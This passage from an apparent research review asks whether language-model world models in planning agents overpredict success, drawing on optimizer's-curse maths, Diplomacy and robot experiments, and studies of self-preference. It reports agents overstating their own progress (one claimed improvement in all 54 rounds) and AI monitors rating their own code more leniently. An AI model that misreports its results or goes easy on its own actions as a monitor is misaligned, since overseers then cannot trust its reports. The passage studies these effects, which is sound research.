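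To show that a model fills gaps by assuming success, researchers would need pairs of histories in which an earlier step succeeded in one and failed in the other. They would also have to count wrongly predicted successes and wrongly predicted failures separately. Some of the Android pairs already fit this design. If a model predicts that a copied file will appear in the destination folder whether the user confirmed or cancelled the copy, it is assuming success. But the benchmark's main scores combine both histories, so they don't show whether the models favor success.

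### Post-training

A *base* model is trained only to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, which produces the *chat* model that most agents use. If people prefer encouraging answers, a chat model might learn to predict that whatever the user attempts will work. A direct test would compare the false success rates of the base and chat versions of one model when both are used as world models for the same actions.

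Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, made that kind of comparison, but for probability judgments about short stories with no actions to execute and no true answers. For each of 60 scenarios, such as someone sitting an exam, they asked a model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. Their score is

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

with both probabilities in percent. They call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. By this measure, 14 of 16 current models were optimistic, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were pessimistic.

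They also compared 11 base models with their chat versions. Post-training lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points. The score rose by 54 points in the one Gemma pair and fell by 3 in the one Mistral pair, though the Mistral base model gave a usable answer only about 11% of the time. The opposite changes across families suggest that post-training has no single general effect on these judgments.

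The score doesn't measure optimism, because it is equivalent to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which stays the same if the two probabilities are swapped. A model scores +10 whether it gives success 70% and failure 40% or the reverse. In the paper's opening example, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. This forecast scores −15, which counts as pessimistic even though it sounds hopeful.

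The score measures how far a model overrates whichever outcome the question mentions. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge this for GPT-5.4-mini, whose average estimates were about 57% for success and 56% for failure. The score also depends on the question's wording. In a smaller test with seven models, questions about how significant the opportunities and risks were gave only positive scores, while questions about whether to recommend a course of action gave negative scores for six of the seven.

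The same problem limits the benchmark's evidence on reporting bias. Human writing uses more positive words in some languages than in others. Because average scores barely changed across six languages, Cho and Koshiyama conclude that models don't inherit this difference. But a score that treats success and failure alike can't show whether a model picked up a positive tone from its training text.

A model that overrates whichever outcome the question mentions could still predict success too often when an agent uses it for planning. If the prompt asks whether clicking "Place order" will place the order, such a model would be too ready to say yes. Researchers could ask the same model, in a separate prompt, whether the click will fail, and then execute the click to see which answer was closer. They could repeat this over many actions, with base and chat versions, to distinguish a lean towards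 success from a habit of agreeing with the question.

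## Does choosing the best-looking action make the overestimate worse?

An agent can overestimate the success of its chosen action even if its world model's errors average zero across all candidate actions. When the agent picks the candidate with the highest predicted success, that candidate may rank first because it is good or because its prediction was too high. Overestimates are therefore more common among chosen actions than among all candidates. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that this *selection effect* applies to anyone who ranks options by imperfect estimates and then accepts the top-ranked option's estimate without correcting it.

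In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. The effect shrinks when the options differ in value, because a clearly better option can have the highest estimate without a large positive error. It shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported, because some of that paper's figures came from a faulty simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, even though the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

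### The normal case

Suppose the candidates' true chances of success are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation t. The world model's estimate for each candidate is the true chance plus an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(s² + t²). If m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, the highest of N estimates is on average

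predicted success of the chosen action = μ + m√(s² + t²).

To find the real success, we need to know how much of a high estimate to believe. For normal variables, the expected true value of a candidate with estimate x is

μ + (t² / (s² + t²)) × (x − μ).

The fraction is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between candidates. Putting the expected highest estimate in place of x gives

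real success of the chosen action = μ + m t² / √(s² + t²),

and the overestimate is the difference between the two results, m s² / √(s² + t²).

For example, let the mean be 0.5, with t = 0.1 and s = 0.2. With ten candidates, m is 1.54, so the chosen action has a predicted success of 0.84 and a real success of 0.57. The estimates are unbiased for the ten candidates taken together, but the one the agent acts on is too high by more than a quarter. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of candidates:

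| Candidates (N) | m | Predicted success | Real success | Real success with perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

More candidates help here, but predicted success rises five times as fast as real success. If s were only 0.05, ten candidates would give a predicted success of 0.67 and a real success of 0.64. The overestimate therefore depends on how large the errors are relative to the real differences between candidates. The formula is only a guide because a normal distribution has no upper limit, so with the original, larger errors and 100 candidates, it gives a predicted chance of 1.06.

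The web agents described earlier keep N fairly small. WMA samples 20 actions but simulates only the three most frequent, and frequency doesn't depend on predicted success, so the relevant m is 0.85 rather than 1.87. WebDreamer averages over several simulations, which reduces the part of the error that varies between them but doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake about the checkout page every time.

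### Errors that all candidates share

If the world model adds the same amount b to every estimate, the predicted success of the chosen action rises by b and the choice stays the same. In the example with ten candidates, b = 0.1 raises the predicted success from 0.84 to 0.94, while the real success is still 0.57. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) also derives an overestimate with the same two parts, for systems that test several changes to themselves and keep the best. Its formula has one term for selection and another for the error that all the changes share.

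A related bound doesn't require errors to be normally distributed. Because the chosen action's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best action, the agent loses no more real success than the chosen action's error minus the best action's error. *CriticJEPA* (2026), a study of world models for simulated robots, uses this argument to show that only differences in error can make an agent rank actions wrongly. Average optimism over all candidates, which many evaluations report, is therefore an unreliable measure of how well an agent chooses.

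A shared error does matter when the agent compares a prediction with a fixed threshold, as agents that use the world model as a verifier do. Selection then occurs even with a single candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the example of a change that makes things worse by an amount e, measured with an unbiased normal error of standard deviation e. If the system accepts the change only when it appears to be an improvement, the error in the accepted cases averages about 1.53e, so a loss of e looks on average like a gain of about half of e.

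Most false successes are not shared by all candidates, so they can change the ranking. For example, a model that predicts success for every click on "Place order" overrates only the clicks that fail. The yes-or-no predictions from the measurement section show how this limits an agent. Suppose 30% of candidates would succeed, the false success rate is 60%, the false failure rate is 5%, and errors are independent. The agent picks at random among the candidates predicted to succeed, or among all candidates if there are none.

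| Candidates | Predicted success of the choice | Real success | Real success with perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.5% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 97% | 40% | 66% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 40% | 97% |

The real success rate levels off at 40%, the precision of predicted success, because the agent can't tell from the predictions which successes are real. In this example, the model already overestimates success by about 40 percentage points before the agent chooses an action, and selecting among ten candidates raises the overestimate to about 60 points.

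### Diplomacy plans inside and outside the model

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* provides the best experimental evidence from language models, using the game Diplomacy. Seven players move armies and fleets on a map of Europe to capture supply centers. They write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect together, so an army's advance can fail because another player ordered a unit into the same province. A rules engine computes the true result of any set of orders. It exactly reproduced 99.7% of the 33,279 recorded human games used to check it.

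In the planning tests, the agent plays one country against six opponents. All seven follow DipNet, a policy trained to imitate human players, and the opponents always issue the orders DipNet ranks highest. The agent succeeds if, after ten phases (rounds of orders), it has at least as many supply centers as it started with.

The researchers played 500 starting boards in the engine, where the agent succeeded 65% of the time. They then played the same boards inside a language model, which predicted each new board. Finally, they replayed the agent's orders from the language-model games in the engine. During the replay, the opponents chose new orders for the true board, and any order that was illegal on that board had no effect. In one version of the test, the model saw only the agent's orders and had to anticipate everyone else's. In the other, it saw all the players' orders and only had to apply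 the rules.

They tested two small Qwen models, each fine-tuned on 20,000 examples from human games, and two prompted commercial models. The results are in percent, and the last column follows by subtraction:

| World model | Orders the model saw | Success inside the model | Success on replay | Optimism gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Own only | 82.8 | 41.2 | +41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Own only | 82.8 | 42.2 | +40.6 |
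| GPT-6-Luna | Own only | 61.0 | 38.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6-Sol | Own only | 83.6 | 39.8 | +43.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Everyone's | 55.8 | 50.8 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Everyone's | 55.6 | 50.6 | +5.0 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Everyone's | 18.2 | 34.2 | −16.0 |
| GPT-6-Sol | Everyone's | 41.0 | 41.4 | −0.4 |

Every model greatly overestimated success when it wasn't given the other players' orders. With everyone's orders, the gap between estimated and actual success was small for three models. GPT-6-Luna underestimated success, but it often failed to produce a valid board, and the researchers counted those games as failures. The results were similar when they gave the agent a different version of DipNet, trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). When the smaller Qwen model was given only this agent's orders, the agent's plans succeeded 85.2% of the time inside the model and 46.4% on replay.

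The 41.6-point gap for the smaller Qwen model has two parts. The same agent succeeded 82.8% of the time in the imagined game and 65.0% in the real engine, so 17.8 points come from the imagined game being easier. The other 23.8 points are the drop from 65.0% to 41.2% when the agent had to follow orders written for imagined boards and could not adapt.

The agent got a single set of orders from DipNet in each phase and didn't use the world model to compare alternatives, so neither part of the overestimate comes from selection, which would add to these gaps.

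One possible explanation is that the models underestimate how much the opponents will interfere. The researchers compared each model's next-board predictions with a simple baseline that assumes every order succeeds. If the baseline sees only the agent's orders, it leaves everyone else's units where they are. The scores below are exact matches in percent, for all phases and for movement phases alone, in which the players' orders can conflict:

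| Predictor | Everyone's orders, all phases | Everyone's orders, movement | Own orders only, all phases | Own orders only, movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every order succeeds | 51.1 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 29.1 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.5 | 10.1 | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.7 | 23.6 | 20.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.1 | 30.8 | 20.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 320,000 examples | 88.4 | 77.0 | 25.4 | 1.9 |

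The fine-tuned models clearly beat the baseline in movement phases when given everyone's orders, so they had learned something about which orders fail. None did when given only the agent's orders. Sixteen times as much training data raised the smaller Qwen model's score from 23.6% to 77.0% with everyone's orders, but only from 1.6% to 1.9% with the agent's orders alone.

This doesn't prove that the models make the baseline's assumption. A predicted board counts as wrong if a single unit of any player is out of place, so a model could judge the agent's own orders fairly well and still score close to zero. The researchers also used the baseline only for single predictions, so it has no optimism gap to compare with the models'. A more useful score for this question would be the share of the agent's failed moves that each model predicted would succeed.

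### Choosing among Diplomacy orders

In a separate experiment on 200 starting boards, the agent did use the world model to choose its orders. At each movement phase, it considered up to ten sets of orders: DipNet's usual orders and random variations on them. The world model predicted the board after each set. A set's value was the number of supply centers the agent would hold on the predicted board, plus 0.1 for each surviving unit. The agent then executed the set with the highest value.

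When the world model was given the opponents' orders, the agent gained more supply centers as the number of candidates grew. With ten candidates, the Qwen model trained on 320,000 examples was nearly as useful for choosing among them as the engine. When the same model was given only the agent's orders, choosing among candidates gained almost nothing. In a further test with up to 32 candidates, the predicted gain of the chosen set of orders kept growing as candidates were added, but its real gain in the engine did not.

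This matches the normal case when s is much larger than t. It isn't a perfect test of the formula, which assumes that all candidates are equally good on average. Here, one candidate was DipNet's preferred set and the rest were variations that may have been worse, so some real skill at choosing could have gone into avoiding them. But the engine and the better-informed model found improvements among candidates made in the same way, so the failure to improve came from inaccurate predictions.

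Another test more directly measures the errors that differ between candidates. The researchers replaced the agent's orders in recorded positions and kept the cases where the old and new orders led to exactly the same board. A perfect model would predict no difference in these cases. When given only the agent's orders, the two fine-tuned models predicted a difference in 52% and 60% of them. When given everyone's orders, they did so in 33% and 29%. Some of the falsely predicted differences may not have affected the agent's supply centers, but those that did would make one candidate look better than another even though both led to the same board.

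The commercial models did worse with more information, at 90% for GPT-6-Luna and 83% for GPT-6-Sol when they were given everyone's orders. Part of this is randomness. In a test that repeated identical prompts in 17 groups, with the setting meant to make the output as repeatable as possible, GPT-6-Sol gave consistent predictions in only three groups and GPT-6-Luna in two. When an agent uses such a model to choose the best of ten candidate actions, its choice depends partly on which prediction happened to come out high.

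Selection can also affect training. The researchers trained a new policy on the agent's orders from successful games, with success determined by either the engine or the world model. In the world model (again the one with 320,000 examples and only the agent's orders), 72.5% of games counted as successful, compared with 62.9% of games from the same starting boards in the engine. The imagined successes used for training therefore probably include some plans that would have failed in the engine. The new policy succeeded 54.0% of the time after 2,000 real games and 47.5% after 2,000 imagined games. False successes may explain only part of this difference, because imagined games can differ from real ones in other ways too.

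### Passing over actions that would have worked

A planner can choose bad actions even when its world model doesn't predict whether they will succeed. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) studies JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, two visual world models for simulated navigation and robot tasks. Each model turns an image into a list of numbers and predicts what those numbers would be after a sequence of actions. It then scores the sequence by how close the predicted numbers are to those for a picture of the goal. The planner samples many sequences, keeps the ones with the best scores, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats.

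Zhang and Li executed every sequence from the planner's last round, each time from the same starting state, to see whether the search had found a sequence that worked and whether the score would have picked it. The table gives JEPA-WM's results over 144 episodes per task, in percent. The small search has 5 rounds of 64 sequences. The large one has 30 rounds of 300, which is the setting released with the model.

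| Task | Search | At least one final sequence works | Top-scored sequence works | Random final sequence works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze (move a ball through a maze) | Small | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 |
| PointMaze | Large | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Push-T (push a block into place) | Small | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 |
| Push-T | Large | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Wall (reach the next room through a door) | Small | 36.1 | 29.9 | 3.9 |
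| Wall | Large | 84.0 | 74.3 | 71.7 |

After a small search, the top-scored sequence was much more likely to work than a random one, but it often failed when another sequence would have worked, especially in PointMaze. After a large search, it was about as likely to work as a random one. Zhang and Li suggest that this is because many rounds of filtering by the same score leave only the differences that the score measures least accurately.

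The large search still made the planner more successful. In Push-T, the share of episodes in which a single plan worked rose from 12.5% to 67.4%. Unlike the Diplomacy agent, which only picks from a longer list, this planner also uses its scores to generate better candidates. An imperfect score can guide that process well and still be unreliable for making the final choice. Replanning also hid many bad choices. In PointMaze with the small search, success rose from 61.8% to 89.6% when the planner could observe the result and plan again.

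Better prediction would fix only some of these mistakes. Zhang and Li also scored each sequence by the actual image it led to, which removes prediction error. They measured the gap between the top-scored sequence and the best one available, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best and 1 means choosing at random. For JEPA-WM's final sequences after a small search, using the actual image lowered the gap from 0.61 to 0.06 in PointMaze but only from 0.58 to 0.53 in Push-T, where the main problem was the score itself. A web agent could have the same problem if its scorer gives half credit to an error page, even if the world model predicts that page accurately.

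### When more candidates do harm

Extra candidates never lower real success in the two invented examples above, but they can if the worst candidates also have the largest upward errors. Suppose 90% of candidates have a real and predicted success of 0.6, while the other 10% always fail but have a predicted success of 0.9. With one candidate, average real success is 0.54. With ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one is bad, in which case the agent chooses a bad one. Average predicted success rises to 0.80 and average real success falls to 0.21.

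A robot experiment in *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026) shows this kind of decline. The robot's policy proposed N actions, and a critic (a model that estimates how well an action will turn out, without predicting the next state) picked the best. As N grew, the critic's estimate for the chosen action rose further above the average, while the robot's actual success rate collapsed. On every task the robot could do at all, choosing from more than four candidates never worked better than choosing from four. The researchers attribute this to unusual actions that the critic had little data on and sometimes rated far too highly. The same critic worked well when they used it to make small adjustments to the policy's normal actions.

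Language-model agents could have this problem if they widen their search by sampling more unusual actions, since a world model will have been trained on fewer examples of what those actions do. In the Diplomacy results, real gains level off rather than fall, and most of the uncertainty in that game is about other players. Researchers could test web agents directly in WebArena, where they can reset the site. They would run every candidate action from the same page and compare predicted with real success, both for the chosen actions and for all candidates. If the overestimate is larger for the chosen actions and grows with the number of candidates, selection is adding to it.

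## Do models judge their own plans more leniently than plans from other sources?

In WebDreamer and many similar agents, one language model both proposes the actions and predicts their results. If the model judges its own plans more leniently than other plans, it will miss more failures when the agent is used than in a test on another agent's log. Most of the evidence comes from block puzzles and code, where a program can check whether the plan or code works.

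*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) reports an early test of GPT-4 on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a robot hand rearranges stacked blocks and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. GPT-4 wrote a plan, then judged in a separate prompt whether the plan was valid. If it rejected the plan, it tried again using its own criticism, until it approved a plan or had made 15 attempts. The researchers checked the final plans with VAL, a program that applies the puzzle's rules exactly. Over 100 puzzles, GPT-4 had approved 38 of the 45 invalid final plans and 54 of the 55 valid ones.

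The 84% figure (38 of 45) probably overstates GPT-4's false success rate. The loop ended as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so most of the invalid plans it caught were replaced by later attempts and aren't counted. The runs averaged 3.48 attempts, so GPT-4 checked about 348 plans and approved 92, but the published figures cover only 8 of the roughly 256 it rejected. If the other rejected plans were all invalid, the false success rate over every plan GPT-4 checked was 13%. The missing rejections don't affect the precision of its approvals, which was 59% (54 of the 92 approved plans worked).

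GPT-4 saw no plans from other sources, so the test can't show whether it favored its own. Its approval of invalid plans has at least four possible explanations. One is *general leniency*, meaning that the model predicts success too often no matter who wrote the plan.

Another is *self-attribution bias*, a more favorable rating of the same action, with the same wording, when its presentation in the prompt implies that the rater produced it (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Attribution Bias*).

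The model might also prefer familiar text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied *self-preference*, in which a model scores its own text above other text that people consider equally good. The paper found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognize their own writing to some extent. Khullar and colleagues cite later work by Wataoka and colleagues (2024), who traced the preference to text that the model can easily predict. A model's own text is usually easy for it to predict, but a plan by a similar model might be too.

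The remaining explanation is *shared error*, in which the policy and the world model make the same mistake. Suppose a shop doesn't fill in the buyer's saved address at checkout, but a model acts as if it does. As the policy, the model leaves the address field empty, and as the world model, it predicts that the order will go through. It would make the same prediction about any plan with this flaw, but its own plans have the flaw more often than plans from other sources.

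These explanations call for different remedies. Checking the plan in a fresh conversation could remove self-attribution bias, but a shared error would remain unless a different model or outside information exposed it.

### The same code in a different part of the conversation

A conversation with a chat model alternates between the user's turns and the model's turns. Khullar and colleagues tested whether a model rates an action differently depending on which turn contains it. They used 10 models and three formats:

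- In the baseline format, the action is in the user's turn of a new conversation.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in one response.
- In the previous-turn format, the action is in one of the model's earlier turns, and the user then asks for a rating.

In their test of code correctness, models wrote patches (changes to a program's code) for issues from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common. A patch counted as working if it passed the project's own tests. The table shows the AUROC, which is the chance that a model rated a random working patch higher than a random failing one.

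| Format | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 |

When the code was in the model's own turn, the model's ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. This made the model more likely to mistake a failing patch for a working one.

The paper is unclear about which model gave the ratings behind the 0.99. One passage gives it as the baseline for a model rating its own code. Another gives it as the result in the same-turn and previous-turn formats when the code is not the rater's own, and names Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, as the rater. The caption of the related figure describes a third comparison, between GPT-5 rating its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's patches. If the caption is right, the two conditions differ in the rater as well as in whether the rater wrote the code, and some of the drop from 0.99 to 0.89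 could be because GPT-5 is a worse judge of these patches. The three values therefore don't isolate self-attribution bias.

A separate comparison avoids this problem. Models rated their own and one another's patches in the baseline and previous-turn formats, and the researchers calculated how much each rater's scores changed between formats. Because each rater scored the same patches in both formats, differences in the raters' skill don't affect the comparison. Scores rose most when models rated their own patches. Putting another model's patch in the rater's own turn often had little effect.

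Authorship alone also had little effect. In the comments on *Self Attribution Bias When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves*, a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers reports "minimal systematic leniency" towards a model's own patches in the baseline format. So in this test, the bias mostly appeared when the model had written the code and the code was also in its own turn.

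Shared error and a preference for familiar text can't easily explain this pattern, because both should also affect ratings in a new conversation. But the test may have been poorly suited to detecting shared error. A rater that separates working from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99 misses hardly any failures, so few misses can come from errors it shares with the model that wrote the patch. The researchers also compared average ratings over all patches, without matching one model's failures to similar failures by another.

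Telling the models who wrote the code had little effect on how harmful they rated insecure patches. When the code stayed in the user's turn and only the stated author changed, each model's average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. The code's position in the conversation therefore matters more than a label such as "another model wrote this".

The experiments don't establish why the position matters. A reader of the LessWrong post asked whether the effect came from repeating the content in the conversation or from repeating the steps that led up to it. Khullar and colleagues also cite *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui et al., 2025), which found that models corrected errors from outside sources but failed to correct identical errors in their own output. Because the errors were identical, shared error can't explain the difference.

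Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the harmfulness of code, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. When models rated an action's risk instead of its correctness, they were also usually more lenient if the action appeared to be their own, though not for every model and task.

For planning agents, the effect should depend on how the agent calls its world model. WebDreamer sends each candidate action in a separate prompt, which resembles the baseline format, so self-attribution bias is probably weak there. An agent that proposes an action and predicts its result in the same response is more prone to the bias. Both conclusions are extrapolated from ratings of code patches, which is a different task from predicting the next page.

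### Overconfidence about any plan

Models can be far too optimistic even when nothing in the prompt presents the work as their own. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran three models as coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. For each task, new agents based on the same model estimated the chance of success. One made its estimate from the task and the existing code, before the patch was written. Another reviewed the finished patch in a new conversation. Both could read the code but not run it.

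| Model | Real success | Predicted before the attempt | Predicted from the patch | AUROC from the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.55 |

Gemini succeeded on 22% of the tasks, but the reviewing agents predicted a 77% success rate. Across all three models, the reviewers gave 72% of the failing patches at least a 70% chance of being correct. They also barely distinguished working patches from failing ones. Compared with the 0.99 on SWE-bench, this suggests that a model's ability to spot bad patches depends heavily on the tasks, though the models and prompts also differed.

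The predictions were already much too high before any patch existed. Neither familiar wording nor self-attribution can explain that, because there was no plan to recognize. General leniency fits better, although shared error is still possible, because a model that misunderstands a task may both underestimate its difficulty and write a patch that fails.

Kaddour and colleagues also compared reviews of a model's own patches with reviews of patches by another model, on only 25 tasks:

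| Reviewer | Predicted success of GPT's patches | Predicted success of Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini | 91% | 72% |

Both models rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. GPT had solved more of the full set of tasks, so much of the difference may reflect real quality. Averaging over the two models, an approach suggested by a commenter on the LessWrong post, cancels out differences in quality between authors and makes the effect of authorship easier to see. The models gave their own patches an average of 73% and each other's patches 71%. Twenty-five tasks are too few to rule out moderate favoritism, but the result supports Kaddour and colleagues' conclusion that self-preference isn't the main cause of the overconfidence. The overestimates in every combination of reviewer and author also support that conclusion.

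Agents also underestimate how much work remains. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four environments: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a search task, SWE-bench, and a simulated warehouse. The researchers recorded each run, then showed the same model every partial run and asked how much more budget it needed to finish. The budget was in tokens for some tasks, and in money, time and storage space for the warehouse. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible.

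In all 20 combinations of model and environment, predictions that missed the true value were more often too low than too high. On runs that eventually failed, after 60% of the budget had been used, the models still predicted more than 70% of the time that the task was feasible. GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed between 29% and 46% of their runs on the search task and scored zero at identifying failures. Those runs lasted only two to four turns on average, so the models had few chances to detect a problem.

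Some of these errors may be less serious than they look, because a run that eventually failed may still have had a good chance of success when the model made its prediction. Lin and colleagues also showed each model only its own runs, presented as its conversation history, so self-attribution bias could have added to any general leniency. They could test this by also showing each model some of the other models' runs.

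Lenient judgments can also come from missing evidence. In a preliminary draft, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly edit a web page to attract more sign-ups from simulated users. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of its edits had no effect or reduced sign-ups. This alone is weak evidence of self-deception, since an agent told to improve a page will naturally describe its edit as an improvement.

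The more informative comparison uses a separate, stronger model as the judge. It could read the page and the edits but not the number of sign-ups. Of the edits it accepted, 44% made the results worse, and it rejected 38% of the edits that helped. On another task, where the files showed whether the agent had succeeded, the judge made no false acceptances. Park and Choi therefore attribute the errors to what the judge could see rather than to its ability. Hidden state can cause such errors in judging plans from any source.

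### Mistakes that the policy and the world model share

Errors shared between planning and prediction are a particular concern for preconditions. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four models on planning problems with solutions of 2 to 30 actions. The most common failure was an action whose preconditions were not met. The models also rarely recognized impossible problems, although the researchers had told them some might be impossible. The study did not test how models judge plans, but a model that overlooks a precondition when proposing an action may well overlook it again when predicting the result.

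Suppose, as an invented example, that the world model shares some false beliefs with the policy, such as the belief that the shop fills in the address. The world model misses 90% of the failures these beliefs cause and 30% of all other failures. If the shared beliefs cause 80% of the failures in the policy's plans but only 20% of those in plans from outside, the world model would miss 78% of the failures in the policy's plans and 42% of those in outside plans.

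| Source of the failing plans | Failures from shared beliefs that are missed | Other failures that are missed | False success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own policy | 0.8 × 90% = 72% | 0.2 × 30% = 6% | 78% |
| Outside | 0.2 × 90% = 18% | 0.8 × 30% = 24% | 42% |

The false success rate is 36 points higher for the agent's own plans, although the world model applies the same standard to every plan and doesn't know who wrote it. In general, if q is the share of failures that come from shared beliefs, and the world model misses a share h of those and a share l of the others, then

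difference in false success rate = (q_own − q_outside) × (h − l).

Here, that is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The difference disappears if shared beliefs cause the same proportion of failures in both groups of plans, or if the world model detects both kinds of failure equally well.

This can make a world model look more accurate in testing than it is in use. Suppose that half of all plans work and the world model predicts success for every plan that works. When it predicts success, it is right 70% of the time for outside plans but only 56% of the time for plans by its own policy. A developer who tested it on logs from a different agent would see the 70% figure.

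Earlier studies had a model choose between its own answer and a better one, and counted every vote for its own as self-preference. But a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognize a better answer from another source. Any comparison between a model's own failures and those of others has to account for this. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) partly does so for answers to questions. It replaces the model's own answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measures how often the model votes for that one.

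Much of the apparent self-preference disappeared when the researchers subtracted each model's votes for other models' wrong answers. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B had voted for its own wrong answers 54% of the time, but only 20 points remained after the subtraction. Llama-3.2-3B's rate fell from 31% to −5%, meaning it slightly favored other models' wrong answers. Over 37,448 questions, only 51% of the earlier findings were still statistically significant.

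The correction requires both answers to be wrong, but not in the same way, so a model can still repeat its own error when it judges. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own wrong answers. If the correct answer was C, and a model chose B while the other model chose D, the first model may prefer B because it still rates B as correct. Comparing cases in which both models chose the same wrong option would rule this out.

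A model can nevertheless catch many mistakes in its own plans. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) gave models the rules of each puzzle and told them to go through the plan in order, checking each action's preconditions and working out the resulting state. If the model found an error, it wrote a new plan. On Blocksworld puzzles with three to five blocks, this raised accuracy from 49.8% to 89.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 68% to 89.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, didn't improve on Blocksworld.

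In one version, Gemini checked each plan five times and used the majority verdict, and the results were close to those with a perfect checker. A majority vote removes random errors but not mistakes the model makes every time, so shared false beliefs were probably rare in this test. One likely reason is that the model had written rules for what each action requires, so it didn't have to rely on its own beliefs, as an agent on a shopping site would.

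Bohnet and colleagues used models from 2024 that don't produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, and had each model check only its own plans. We know of no later study of plan checking by reasoning models. Newer results from Kaddour and colleagues suggest that overconfidence persists in more recent models, but those results are about code, which has no short list of preconditions to check.

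### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Answering this question would take an experiment that varies a plan's author and its presentation independently, using failing actions that are otherwise alike. No known study, including these, does this for web or household plans. The cross-model comparison by Khullar and colleagues comes closest because it varies both factors, but it uses code and doesn't match the failures.

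WebArena and ALFWorld would both suit such an experiment because researchers can restore the same starting state. Two models from different developers would propose plans from each state, and the researchers would execute every plan and keep those that failed. They would then pair each failing plan by one model with a failing plan by the other that broke down in the same state because of the same unmet precondition. Each model would predict the result of both plans, once with the plan in the user's turn of a new conversation and once with it in the model's own earlier turn. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the false success rates:

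| Explanation | Own plans compared with outside plans, both in the user's turn | Effect of moving a plan to the model's own turn |
|---|---|---|
| General leniency | Equally high | None |
| Familiar text | Higher for own plans, until a third model rewords them all | Little or none |
| Self-attribution bias | About equal | Higher, especially for own plans |
| Shared error | Higher for own plans, until the failures are matched by cause | None |

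More than one explanation could be true, so the researchers would have to estimate the size of each effect. They could estimate the effect of shared error by comparing the results before and after matching plans that fail for the same reason. In the invented example, matching would reduce the 36-point difference to zero. If a difference remained after matching and rewording the plans removed it, familiar text would be the likely cause.

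A test of whether models favor familiar text would need plans with several steps or some written reasoning, because a single action, such as the command to click "Place order", looks the same whichever model proposes it. The test should also include plans that work, so that the researchers can measure how often the model wrongly predicts failure.

The experiment would need nearly 400 failing plans by each author to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false success rates of 50% and 60%, if the researchers treated the two groups as independent. Detecting an effect of presentation would usually require fewer plans, because the same plan can appear in both formats.

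## Does planning with an unreliable predictor still help the agent?

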